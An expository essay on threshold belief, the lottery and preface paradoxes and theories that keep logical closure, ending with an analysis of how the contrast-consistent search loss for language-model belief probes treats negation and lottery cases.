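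A person's coherent credences can be represented by giving a weight to each world she has not ruled out, with the weights adding up to 1. Her credence in a statement is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. In a fair lottery with three tickets and one winner, there are three worlds, each with a weight of 1/3. Ticket 1 loses in two of them, so her credence that it will lose is 2/3.

Additivity follows because statements that cannot both be true are true in different worlds, so the weights of those worlds add up. Exactly one of p and not-p is true in every world, so their credences add up to 1. They can't both be above 0.5, but they can both be exactly 0.5, as with a fair coin. Credence also has a counterpart to single-premise closure, which is that a conclusion is at least as likely as a premise that entails it. *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) uses the example of inferring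 that something has four sides from the premise that it is square. The conclusion is true in every world where the premise is true, so it would be absurd to find the premise more likely.

Two of these results also hold for threshold belief. Someone with coherent credences can't believe both p and not-p, because her credences in them would add up to more than 1. If her credence in A reaches the threshold, so does her credence in anything A entails.

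The argument against believing both a statement and its negation requires a threshold above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, someone would believe that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails. Van Eijck and Renne point out that even then this person would never believe one statement that contradicts itself, since its probability is 0.

The coin also shows why two of the other laws fail for threshold belief. A sensible person believes neither "heads" nor "tails", so she doesn't believe exactly one of them. But she believes "heads or tails", which violates additivity because 0 + 0 is not 1. The gap between belief and disbelief grows with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, she has no belief either way about any statement she gives a credence between 0.1 and 0.9. The confidence term in the loss for contrast-consistent search doesn't allow for this gap.

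### What happens to conjunctions

Conjunction closure fails at every threshold below 1, even with only two beliefs. If A and B are independent and each has a credence equal to the threshold t, their conjunction has a credence of t², which is less than t. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the conjunction has a credence of 0.81.

Van Eijck and Renne, who count a statement as believed only if its credence exceeds the threshold, prove that modus ponens also fails at every threshold. For a threshold of 0.9, their construction amounts to a race in which horse 2 has a 90% chance of winning and horses 1 and 3 have 5% each. A spectator believes that horse 1 will not win, which has a probability of 0.95. She also believes that if horse 1 does not win, horse 2 will. This is false only if horse 3 wins, so it has a probability of 0.95 too. But she does not believe the conclusion that horse 2 will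 win, because its probability is exactly 0.9.

Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, thinks that a reasonable person would sometimes accept each of several claims without accepting their conjunction. Suppose a lottery is just large enough for him to accept of any one ticket that it will lose. He will say that a particular ticket won't win, but if asked whether two particular tickets will both lose, he will say that he doesn't know and give the probability. On Kyburg's view, a valid argument obliges us to accept its conclusion only if we are willing to accept the conjunction of its premises, not just each premise separately.

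Although a conjunction can be less probable than its parts, it cannot be less probable by just any amount. Its credence always lies between two limits:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

The upper limit again follows from single-premise closure, since "A and B" entails each of A and B. For the lower limit, Edgington uses a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, that must lie lengthwise in it. End to end they would measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. They cannot overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match. The box stands for all the worlds and each match for the worlds where one statement is true, so the length of the overlap is the probability of the conjunction.

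The more likely the two statements are to be false together, the closer the conjunction's probability is to the upper limit. Makinson's *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* gives the exact relation and traces the lower limit to George Boole in 1854. The probability that "A and B" is false is the probability that A is false, plus the probability that B is false, minus the probability that both are. For the matches, this is 0.1 + 0.2 minus the probability that both are false. If the two statements are never false together, the conjunction has a probability of 0.7. If they are independent, it is 0.72. If B is false whenever A is, it is 0.8, the same as for B alone. If two beliefs rest on the same witness, their conjunction may therefore be almost as probable as the less probable of the two.

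### Adams's rule

The lower limit on conjunctions is a special case of a more general rule about valid arguments. The uncertainty of a statement, u, is 1 minus its probability. If the premises A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ together entail the conclusion C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with recognizing the importance of this rule. The rule holds because, in a valid argument, at least one premise is false in every world where the conclusion C is false. The total weight of the worlds where C is false therefore can't exceed the total weight of the worlds where some premise is false, which is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

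In Edgington's example, a notice says that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. A student meets Bright hurrying away from the building and concludes that Dullard will give it. If he is 99% sure of the notice and 99% sure that Bright is not lecturing, he must be at least 98% sure of his conclusion.

The rule applies only if the premises entail the conclusion. If you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, you must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But in a tennis competition where everyone plays everyone, you can be 90% sure that Mary will beat John and 80% sure that John will beat Sue while being certain that Sue will beat Mary, because all three results can occur together.

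The worst case that the rule allows can occur. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state that if an argument needs all of its premises, some coherent credences make the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If that sum is 1 or more, the conclusion can have a probability of 0. The conclusion of an argument from 100 premises, each with an uncertainty of 0.01, may therefore have a probability of 0, as in the argument that no ticket in a 100-ticket lottery will win.

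But an argument from many premises is much safer if its conclusion would still be true if a few of them were false. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 say that they are Democrats. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion that exactly 629 of these people are Democrats could have probability 0, because it depends on every answer. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is false only if 30 or more of the 629 are not. On average, 6.29 of those 629 answers will be wrong, so the probability that 30 or more are wrong is at most 6.29/30, or about 0.21, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the probability is close to 0.

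This qualifies the complaint that reasoning is useless without conjunction closure, because we can often still rely on conclusions that do not depend on every premise.

### How large an inconsistent set must be

Suppose n statements cannot all be true. Then at most n − 1 of them are true in any world. Adding up their credences counts each world's weight once for every statement true in it, so at most n − 1 times. Since the weights add up to 1, the credences add up to at most n − 1.

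If someone believes n jointly inconsistent statements, each of her credences is at least t, so together they add up to at least n × t. Coherent credences in such statements add up to at most n − 1, so she can't believe them all if t is above (n − 1)/n. No two beliefs are therefore inconsistent if the threshold is above 1/2, no three if it is above 2/3, and no four if it is above 3/4. In *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, Hawthorne and Bovens (1999) use versions of the preface and lottery paradoxes to relate belief to degrees of confidence in this way.

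The smallest example is the lottery with three tickets. A person's credence that any given ticket will lose is 2/3, so with a threshold of 0.6 she believes of each ticket that it will lose. Any two of these beliefs are true if the remaining ticket wins, but all three together contradict her certainty that one ticket will win. The three credences add up to 2, the most that the bound allows for three statements. She does not believe that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, because her credence in that is only 1/3.

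She can profit from betting on beliefs that she knows cannot all be true. Suppose she takes three of the bets described earlier, one on each belief, at $3 each. Exactly two tickets will lose, so two of the bets will pay $5. She spends $9, receives $10 and makes a dollar whichever ticket wins. Someone who held two contradictory beliefs, that ticket 1 will lose and that it will win, and bet on both at the same price, would spend $6 and receive $5, losing a dollar whichever ticket wins.

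As the threshold rises, it takes more beliefs to form an inconsistent set. The table gives the smallest number of beliefs that can be jointly inconsistent at each threshold, and the lowest probability that Adams's rule allows for a conjunction of beliefs.

| Threshold | Smallest inconsistent set of beliefs | Lowest probability of two beliefs together | Lowest probability of ten beliefs together |
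|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.99 |

At 0.9, nine beliefs can always be true together, but ten may not be. In a lottery with ten tickets, each has a probability of exactly 0.9 of losing, so all ten beliefs reach the threshold. At 0.99, the same happens with 100 tickets. (If credence had to exceed the threshold instead of merely reaching it, the smallest sets at 0.9 and 0.99 would have 11 and 101 members.)

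The bound depends on the threshold, not the number of tickets. In the 100-ticket lottery with a threshold of 0.95, a person believes of each ticket that it will lose. She also believes that tickets 1 to 5 will all lose, since the probability of that is 0.95, and she believes the same of tickets 6 to 10 and each later group of five. These 20 group beliefs are already inconsistent, and no set of fewer than 20 beliefs can be inconsistent at that threshold.

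The same method of counting yields laws that are not in the table. Suppose a person believes that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, and that tickets 3 and 4 will both lose. A second pair of statements says that tickets 1 and 3 will both lose, and that tickets 2 and 4 will both lose. Whichever ticket wins, the second pair contains as many true statements as the first. Her credences in the two pairs must therefore have the same sum, so at least one statement in the second pair must reach the threshold. If she believes neither, no coherent credences could produce her beliefs, even though they may be consistent. Van Eijck and Renne prove a stronger and more general version of this law for a threshold of one half. Threshold beliefs therefore need not be jointly consistent, but they must satisfy other logical constraints that span many statements.

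### Accuracy in place of consistency

All of this takes credences for granted. Someone who wants beliefs to be consistent may object that this is a mistake, and that a set of beliefs certain to contain a falsehood is defective whatever the probabilities are. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson answer by judging beliefs on truth alone. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines an author who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. She gains R points for each true belief, loses W points for each false one, and scores nothing for statements she does not believe. She cannot calculate her actual score without knowing which world she is in, but she can compare how two sets of beliefs score in every world she considers possible.

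One set of beliefs dominates another if it scores at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Easwaran proposes that a rational person's beliefs must not be dominated, and he calls such beliefs strongly coherent. He assumes that W is at least as large as R, since otherwise believing both a statement and its negation would score better than believing neither.

For the three-ticket lottery, suppose a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 1.5. Four possible sets of beliefs then score as follows.

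| Beliefs | Ticket 1 wins | Ticket 2 wins | Ticket 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket will win | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One ticket will win; ticket 1 will lose; ticket 2 will lose; ticket 3 will lose | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One ticket will win; ticket 1 will win; ticket 1 will lose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One ticket will win; ticket 1 will win; ticket 2 will lose; ticket 3 will lose | 4 | −1 | −1 |

Someone who believes only that one ticket will win has consistent beliefs, but she does worse in every world than someone who also believes of each ticket that it will lose. So consistency isn't sufficient for meeting Easwaran's standard. It isn't necessary either, because no other set of beliefs dominates the inconsistent set in the second row.

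Easwaran proves this using probabilities as a mathematical tool. The expected score for believing A is R × P(A) − W × (1 − P(A)), which is positive if P(A) is above W/(R + W). Here that threshold is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Someone who believes every statement above the threshold and none below it has the highest possible expected score. If every world has some probability, any set of beliefs that dominated hers would have a higher expected score, which is impossible. So if someone has coherent credences that give every world some probability, her threshold beliefs are undominated if her threshold is W/(R + W).

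The standard forbids believing both p and not-p whenever W is larger than R, because the pair always gains R and loses W, and believing neither scores better, as the third row shows. It also forbids believing a self-contradictory statement, which always loses points, and failing to believe something certain, which always misses out on points. Finally, it requires single-premise closure. Suppose that someone believes that ticket 1 will win but doesn't believe that ticket 2 will lose, which follows from it. If she replaced the first belief with the second, her score would stay the same if ticket 1 or ticket 2 won, and would go up by 2.5 if ticket 3 won.

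Inconsistency among larger numbers of beliefs is forbidden only when the penalty for error is large enough. If n beliefs cannot all be true, at least one of them is false in every world, so together they score at most (n − 1) × R − W. If W is more than n − 1 times R, this is negative, and dropping all n beliefs would improve the score in every world. This condition is equivalent to the threshold W/(R + W) being above (n − 1)/n. The bound is the same as before, but this derivation doesn't use credences, so the bound can apply to a believer who has no numerical degrees of confidence. That suits Easwaran, who regards belief as more basic than credence and treats the probabilities as a summary of a person's beliefs.

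Which set of beliefs scores better therefore depends on R and W. If a false belief loses 3 points instead of 1.5, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the inconsistent beliefs in the second row score 0 in every world. The cautious beliefs in the first row still score 1, so they now dominate the inconsistent ones. Easwaran follows William James in treating the relative importance of gaining truth and avoiding error as a matter of temperament. On this view, two people with the same evidence could differ over whether to hold an inconsistent trio of beliefs without either making a mistake.

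Easwaran's standard is also weak. Nothing dominates the fourth set of beliefs in the table, because no other set scores as well if ticket 1 wins. But believing that ticket 1 will win is just a bad guess. Easwaran accepts that rationality may require more than avoiding dominated beliefs. Similarly, Daoust (2020) suggests that such arguments may show only that we should avoid the options they eliminate, not that we should adopt one of those that remain.

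A better objection for a defender of joint consistency is that Easwaran's score evaluates each belief separately and adds the results, so a false belief lowers the score by the same amount whether or not it makes the whole set inconsistent. Littlejohn also judged beliefs one at a time in the argument about the letters, and someone who rejects that way of judging them has no reason to accept this score. The accuracy argument shows that valuing truth does not by itself require consistency. If consistency matters, it must be for another reason, such as how we use beliefs in reasoning.

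### Contradictions between two beliefs and among many

The lottery does not justify holding two beliefs that contradict each other, however many tickets there are. If a person believes that her train will run and also that it will not, she cannot justify both beliefs by appealing to high probability, because either at least one of them goes against her own credences or her credences are incoherent.

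An inconsistency that appears only when many beliefs are combined may be reasonable, but how many it takes depends on the threshold. Three jointly inconsistent beliefs are acceptable at a threshold of 0.6 but a mistake at 0.9. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson suggests tolerating a known inconsistency if the smallest inconsistent subset of the beliefs is large and removing the inconsistency would have serious drawbacks. He thinks any exact cut-off for size would be partly arbitrary, and observes that Kyburg's lottery is more convincing with a million tickets than with a dozen. Once a threshold is chosen, the (n − 1)/n bound gives a minimum size.

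Makinson thinks it is sensible for the author of the preface to keep checking her sources until she finds too few errors to justify the time. After that, she has good reason to leave the inconsistency unresolved.

A large inconsistent set of beliefs is excusable only if its members are uncertain enough. By Adams's rule, the uncertainties of beliefs that cannot all be true must add up to at least 1. Ten inconsistent beliefs can each have a credence of 0.9, since their uncertainties of 0.1 add up to exactly 1. If someone is 99% confident of each of the ten, the uncertainties add up to only 0.1, and her credences are incoherent whatever her threshold is. Telling a reasonable inconsistency from a mistake therefore sometimes requires knowing how confident a person is of each belief, as well as what she believes.

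## Theories of belief that keep logical closure

Kyburg and Foley respond to the paradoxes by giving up conjunction closure. Other philosophers keep both closure and joint consistency, and instead change the account of when a person believes something.

Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, gives two reasons for wanting beliefs to be consistent. The obvious one is that inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. Clarke considers this shallow, because the best strategy sometimes guarantees a mistake, as in Easwaran's scoring of the three-ticket lottery. The deeper reason is that consistency explains why someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument should accept its conclusion, since nobody can consistently believe the premises and deny the conclusion. If inconsistency can be rational, we need another explanation. Adams's rule offers a partial one, but it requires less confidence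 in the conclusion with every uncertain premise.

The theories that keep closure share a structure. Suppose a person distinguishes finitely many possibilities and her beliefs are closed. She then believes the conjunction of everything she believes. This conjunction is her strongest belief, and she believes exactly the statements it entails. It leaves some possibilities open and rules out the rest. Each theory therefore needs a criterion for which possibilities she may rule out.

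### Belief as certainty

The strictest answer is that a person may rule out only what has a probability of 0, so believing a statement means having a credence of 1 in it. Closure then follows from Adams's rule, because the premises' uncertainties add up to 0. In the 100-ticket lottery, a person believes that one ticket will win but doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose. In the preface case, the writer has a credence of 0.99 in each of her 300 claims, so she believes none of them. She also doesn't believe that the book contains an error, because her credence in that is only 0.951.

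This removes both paradoxes, but it leaves people with almost no beliefs. Isaac Levi defended a view of this kind, while Richard Jeffrey tried to do without binary belief (Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio, 2021, *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*). Most philosophers find both positions too extreme.

Clarke tries to rescue the certainty view by making certainty depend on context. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, which argues against this approach, describes it as letting a person's credence in a statement be 1 in one context and lower in another, even though her evidence is the same. Suppose Jennifer is writing a history book. While she writes the chapters, she ignores the remote ways her claims could be wrong, so she is certain of each one. While she writes the preface, she takes those possibilities seriously and is no longer certain. Her beliefs are consistent within each context.

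Some philosophers make the preface consistent more simply, by pointing out that it is about Jennifer's beliefs, not about history. Clarke thinks this isn't enough, because the contradiction returns if Jennifer also knows exactly which claims she has made.

Clarke supports his solution with an imagined exchange after a lecture. A questioner tells Jennifer that she has made many claims and retracted none, so she has arrogantly claimed to have made no errors. The objection seems absurd. Clarke thinks Jennifer would naturally reply that she has claimed no such thing, rather than say that her beliefs are inconsistent but rational. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because someone who rejects conjunction closure can explain the reply just as well. On that view, Jennifer believes each claim without believing that they are all true.

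Clarke's solution also has a drawback, because there is no single context in which Jennifer has all the beliefs that made the preface seem reasonable. While she thinks about her own errors, she doesn't believe the claims in her book.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

On the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory, people can rationally believe things they are not certain of, as long as their confidence is stable. Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, explains the theory and argues against it. A statement A is stable for a person if her credence in it would stay above 1/2 after learning anything compatible with A. The theory requires a rational person's strongest belief to be stable.

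There is a simple test for stability. The most damaging information that is still compatible with A would eliminate every possibility inside A except the least probable one, w, and would eliminate nothing outside A. The credence in A would then be

P(w) / (P(w) + P(not-A))

This is above 1/2 only if P(w) is greater than P(not-A), so A is stable if each possibility inside it is more probable than all the possibilities outside it combined.

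Suppose someone looking for a parcel has credence 0.6 that it is in the kitchen, 0.3 that it is in the hall and 0.1 that it is in the garage.

| The parcel is in the … | Least probable possibility inside | Total probability outside | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| kitchen or hall | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| kitchen or garage | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| kitchen, hall or garage | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |

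Her credence in "kitchen or garage" starts at 0.7, but it would drop to 0.25 if she learned that the parcel was not in the kitchen.

Any of the three stable statements could be her strongest belief. An early version of the theory requires her to choose the most informative one, so she believes the parcel is in the kitchen. Leitgeb's later versions let her choose a more cautious one, depending on factors such as the stakes.

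Whichever she chooses, her credence in it works as a threshold. If her strongest belief is "kitchen or hall", she believes exactly those statements with a probability of at least 0.9, because a statement that leaves out a possibility inside a stable statement loses more probability than it could gain from everything outside. Leitgeb thus keeps a form of the Lockean thesis, but the threshold has to fit the person's credences. A threshold of 0.7 would not work here because she would believe "kitchen or hall" and "kitchen or garage" but not "kitchen", which follows from the two together.

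In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, the theory gives the same result as the certainty view. A statement that rules out one ticket fails the test because each remaining ticket has a 0.01 probability of winning, the same as the excluded ticket. Statements that rule out more tickets fail by a wider margin. The only stable statement is that one of the 100 tickets will win.

### When a threshold gives closed beliefs

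Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, approach the problem from the other side. They start with ordinary threshold belief and ask when it happens to be closed. They assume that every possibility has some probability and that the threshold is above 1/2. They prove that the beliefs are closed exactly when the least probable statement that still reaches the threshold passes the test above: each possibility inside it must be more probable than everything outside it. Stability at level 1/2 is therefore the only way for threshold beliefs to be closed. (Leitgeb also considers stricter forms of stability, on which the credence must stay above some higher level. Closed threshold beliefs need not meet those.)

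They also prove that a threshold below 1 can give nontrivial closed beliefs only if the probabilities contain a "step", which is a possibility more probable than all the less probable ones put together. Their example has four possibilities, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. We can get these numbers from the parcel example by splitting the garage into the shelf and the car. There is a step at 0.6, which exceeds 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.4, and another at 0.3, which exceeds 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

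Raising the threshold can then break closure as well as restore it. The beliefs are closed for thresholds above 0.5 and up to 0.6, where the strongest belief is "kitchen", but not between 0.6 and 0.7. They are closed again above 0.7 and up to 0.9, where the strongest belief is "kitchen or hall". At 0.95 they are not closed, because the person believes that the parcel is not on the shelf and that it is not in the car, but does not believe that it is in neither place.

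Closure also requires higher credence as a person leaves more possibilities open. If her strongest belief leaves n possibilities open, each must be more probable than everything she has ruled out combined. Flaminio and colleagues conclude that her credence in that belief must be above n/(n + 1). If it leaves open all 1,024 combinations of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, her credence must be above 0.999. A threshold believer who is undecided about many things can therefore keep closure only if she is almost certain of everything she believes.

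Bonzio and colleagues had earlier reached near-certainty by asking how confident an author must be of each claim in order to believe the whole book as well. If the threshold is r and the book makes n claims, it is always enough to have a credence in each claim of at least

s = (n + r − 1)/n

This follows from Adams's rule. The conjunction reaches the threshold r if the claims' uncertainties add up to no more than 1 − r, so each of the n claims may have an uncertainty of up to (1 − r)/n. For a threshold of 0.95, s is 0.995 for ten claims and 0.9995 for 100. For the book with 300 claims, s is about 0.9998, which means expecting about one error in 6,000 claims. Assuming the claims are independent hardly lowers s. Igor Douven and Jos Uffink had found a bound that reduces to the nth root of r in that case, which is also about 0.9998 for the book.

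The requirement rises with every claim the author adds, so one more claim can stop her from believing the whole book even if she is as sure of the new claim as of the others. She could believe an endless series of claims together only if her uncertainty shrank fast enough from one claim to the next. With a threshold of 0.95, credences of 0.975, 0.9875, 0.99375 and so on would be enough, because her uncertainty halves with each claim.

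Bonzio and colleagues call this position quasi-dogmatism, and they explore it without defending it. It protects only the claims on the list. An author with a threshold of 0.95 could meet the condition for her book and still believe of each of 100 lottery tickets that it will lose. They also discuss a result by Gerhard Schurz, which shows that even small doubts about each belief soon break closure. If each new belief has at least a 1% chance of being false, even assuming that all the earlier ones are true, a person with a threshold of 0.95 can believe the conjunction of at most five. The probability that six are all true is at most 0.99⁶, or about 0.94.

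### Dividing the question

Stability depends on which possibilities a person distinguishes. If she asks which of the 100 tickets will win, she can't believe that ticket 1 will lose. If she asks only whether the winner will be ticket 1 or another ticket, the two options have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. "Another ticket" is now stable, so she may believe that ticket 1 will lose, even though her evidence and credence haven't changed.

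The preface shows the same dependence. The table gives the strongest stable belief for four questions about the book with 300 independent claims.

| Question | Strongest stable belief | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Is claim 1 true? | It is true | 0.99 |
| Does the book contain an error? | It does | 0.951 |
| How many errors does it contain? | At most six | 0.967 |
| Exactly which claims are true? | At least one of them is | Almost 1 |

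The last question has 2³⁰⁰ possible answers. Nearly all of them are so improbable that no single answer is more probable than the ones the author would like to rule out put together, and she can rule out only that every claim is false. The third question gives the most sensible result, a belief that there are at most six errors. This fits Leitgeb's suggestion that someone who publishes many claims expresses only the belief that the vast majority of them are true. On this question, however, the author no longer believes the preface's claim that there is an error, because her credence in it, 0.951, is below the new threshold of 0.967.

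This matters for belief probes because contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains them on one yes-or-no question at a time. Suppose a model's beliefs followed stability theory and each contrast pair gave it just two options. A statement would then be stable whenever it was more probable than its negation, so the model could believe the likelier answer to any question on which its credence was not exactly 0.5. In that case, CCS's requirement of a confident answer would be nearly right.

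In the lottery, the model could then believe of each ticket, taken alone, that it will lose. The probe's 100 answers together would contradict the rules of the lottery, although the model's beliefs were consistent within each question. If a prompt instead listed all the tickets and asked which would win, the model would no longer believe that ticket 1 will lose. An accurate probe should then stop reporting that belief, even though the model's credence in it was still 0.99.

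Critics object that belief should not depend on the division in this way. In Staffel's example, a person has these credences about two statements, p and q.

| | q is true | q is false |
|---|---|---|
| p is true | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| p is false | 0.18 | 0.06 |

"p" is stable, since 0.32 is more than 0.18 + 0.06, so she may believe it. Now she also considers whether a coin unrelated to p or q landed heads or tails, which splits each of the four possibilities into equal halves. The less probable p-possibilities now have probability 0.16 each, which is less than the total of 0.24 outside p, so "p" is no longer stable. The strongest thing she may now believe is "p or q".

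Schurz has shown how general the problem is. A person who believes something with credence t loses the belief when she considers an irrelevant question with n equally likely answers, if n is at least t/(1 − t). Nine answers are enough for her to lose a belief with a credence of 0.9, and 99 are enough for one with a credence of 0.99. This happens because each possibility inside the belief has a probability of at most t, so splitting it into n equally likely parts leaves each part with at most t/n. That is no greater than 1 − t, the total probability of the possibilities outside the belief.

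Leitgeb replies by accepting that belief depends on context. He models this on theories of knowledge in which what a person knows depends partly on her stakes, her interests and what she is paying attention to. Staffel suggests he could add that some divisions are more natural than others, and that listing every ticket in a lottery is more natural than singling one out. These replies make the lottery case easier to accept, but they don't help much with the coin, because the person's stakes and her interest in p haven't changed. A defender has to say that merely noticing the coin changes what she may believe.

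A defender also cannot avoid the problem by always using the most detailed division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* points out that a full description of a possible world would specify infinitely many obscure and uninteresting details. The most detailed division would therefore always include another coin.

Still, some dependence on other statements may be unavoidable. In Douven's collection, Franz Dietrich and Christian List show that, under very minimal conditions on rationality, whether a person may believe a statement cannot depend only on her credence in it. In his chapter of the same collection, Leitgeb looks for ways to make his theory less sensitive to context. The coin example is a good reason to want them, because a believer should be able to ignore what is irrelevant.

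### Lin and Kelly's rule

A rule that compares each possibility with the most probable one passes the coin test. Lin and Kelly (2012) propose such a rule, adapted from Levi, in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*. A person starts with a question and its possible answers. She rejects every answer that is far less probable than the most probable one, and believes that the truth is among the rest. Her beliefs are logically closed because she believes whatever is true under every remaining answer, and they are consistent because the most probable answer is never rejected.

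Suppose she rejects any answer less than half as probable as the most probable one. In the example with p and q, the most probable answer has a probability of 0.44, so she rejects the two answers on which p is false and believes p. If she also considers the coin, every probability halves but the ratios stay the same, so she still believes p. In a fair lottery, every ticket is equally likely to win, so she rejects no answer and does not believe that any particular ticket will lose.

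Lin and Kelly require a person's beliefs to fit her credences as she learns, not only at one moment. If she revises her beliefs directly, she must end up with the same beliefs as if she had updated her credences and then applied the rule again. Ratios of probabilities suit this requirement because learning that some answers are wrong scales up the remaining probabilities by the same factor, so their ratios don't change.

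This case is a problem for stability theory. In the version that requires the strongest stable belief, the person who is considering the coin does not believe p. Whether she learns that it landed heads or tails, her credences return to the four original numbers and she must believe p. She therefore knows that she will believe p once she learns the result, but she is not permitted to believe it yet. Mierzewski (2018) found that an impossibility theorem by Lin and Kelly, about combining such rules with standard methods of revising beliefs, applies to Leitgeb's theory.

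Lin and Kelly's own rule avoids the theorem by giving up a standard principle, that new information compatible with a person's beliefs should not make her drop any of them. Suppose the person looking for the parcel rejects any answer less than a fifth as probable as the most probable one. She rejects the garage, which at 0.1 is only a sixth as probable as the kitchen. Then she learns the parcel is not in the kitchen. The hall now has a probability of 0.75 and the garage 0.25, so she no longer rejects the garage. The news was compatible with her original beliefs, which left the hall open, but it made her drop her belief that the parcel was not in the garage. This seems reasonable, because she had rejected the garage only by comparison with the kitchen.

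The preface is a more serious problem. With a cut-off of one tenth, the rule gives the same results as stability theory on the first three questions in the earlier table. On the fourth, the most probable answer is that all 300 claims are true. Any answer with exactly one error is 1/99 as probable, and answers with more errors are even less probable, so the author rejects them all. She therefore believes that her book has no errors, although her credence in that is about 0.05. So the rule also depends on the division, and for detailed questions it can lead to beliefs that are almost certainly false.

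### Smith's normic support

Stability theory and Lin and Kelly's rule use only probabilities and a list of possibilities. Staffel argues that no theory of this kind can explain why it seems wrong to believe that a lottery ticket will lose. Her example is a lottery with six tickets whose chances of winning are 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The statement that ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win is stable, so stability theory allows the holder of ticket 3 to believe that the ticket will lose, which has a probability of 0.89. It forbids the same belief about a ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets, where the probability of losing is 0.999999.

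Leitgeb could say that lotteries always create a context in which belief requires certainty. Staffel replies that stability would then explain nothing, because the context would provide the whole explanation. More generally, any set of credences could describe a lottery, so a theory that uses only credences cannot distinguish lotteries from other cases.

Under Smith's theory of normic support, evidence instead supports a statement when the statement's being false, despite that evidence, would need more explanation than its being true. Staffel illustrates the difference with a case from Lara Buchak. A bus hits a parked car at night. In one version, the only evidence is that the blue bus company runs 90% of the buses in the area. In the other, the blue and red companies each run half the buses, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says the bus was blue. The probability that it was blue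 is 0.9 in both versions. If the bus was red in the second version, the witness must have misseen it or lied, which needs explaining. In the first version, a red bus hitting the car would need no such explanation.

We can rank possibilities by how much explanation they would need, with the most normal ones needing the least. A person may believe whatever is true in all the most normal possibilities that fit her evidence. Closure holds because if A and B are each true in all of those possibilities, so is "A and B". In a fair lottery, any ticket could win without special explanation, so the most normal possibilities include a win for each ticket. A person therefore may not believe that a particular ticket will lose, however large the lottery is.

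Smith's theory keeps closure because it does not require a justified belief to be highly probable. In the preface case, a writer may believe each claim in her book, since she has checked her sources and an error would need an explanation. She may then also believe that the book contains no errors, however many claims it contains, because nothing went wrong in the most normal possibilities. The theory allows this belief even if its probability is 0.05. The writer's record of past mistakes does not by itself justify her statement in the preface that the book contains errors.

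Testimony about an error creates a different difficulty, as in Littlejohn's visitors' book, where the last friend reports a mistake in the earlier entries. At least one friend must be wrong. If a mistake by any one friend would need as much explanation as a mistake by any other, the most normal possibilities each contain exactly one mistake, and every entry is false in one of them. The host could believe all the earlier entries before the last friend wrote hers, but afterwards he may not believe any entry, including hers.

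## Negation as a constraint on a probe

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give opposite values to a statement and its negation. The lottery and preface paradoxes give no reason to object, because the inconsistencies they might justify involve at least three beliefs. Coherent credences in p and not-p sum to 1, so they can't both reach a threshold for belief above 1/2. Theories that keep closure, such as Leitgeb's and Smith's, also rule out believing both.

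A real model may be less coherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, report that widely used ways of estimating a model's confidence violate the conditions for coherent belief even when they look well calibrated. (Calibration means, for example, that about 70% of the statements given 70% confidence are true.) If a model is incoherent about a statement and its negation, a probe trained to make its values for the two add up to 1 would hide the incoherence. The rule would still be correct, and researchers could use it to test a probe trained without it.

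### The CCS loss in a three-ticket lottery

Suppose a model knows the rules of a fair lottery with three tickets and one winner. Its credence should be 2/3 that ticket 1 will lose and 1/3 that it will win. A probe that reported these values would have no consistency loss, since they add up to 1. But it would have a confidence loss of (1/3)², or about 0.11, for each ticket. The table compares these credences with other possible outputs.

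| Outputs | "Will lose" (tickets 1, 2, 3) | "Will win" (tickets 1, 2, 3) | Average loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct credences | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.11 |
| Every ticket will lose | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Every ticket will win | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Only ticket 1 will win | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| No belief about any ticket | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

"Every ticket will lose" contradicts the rules of the lottery, yet it has a lower loss than the correct credences. CCS calculates the loss for each pair separately and then takes the average, so it never compares one ticket with another. All eight ways of answering the three questions with full confidence have a loss of 0, although only three of them describe a possible result of the draw.

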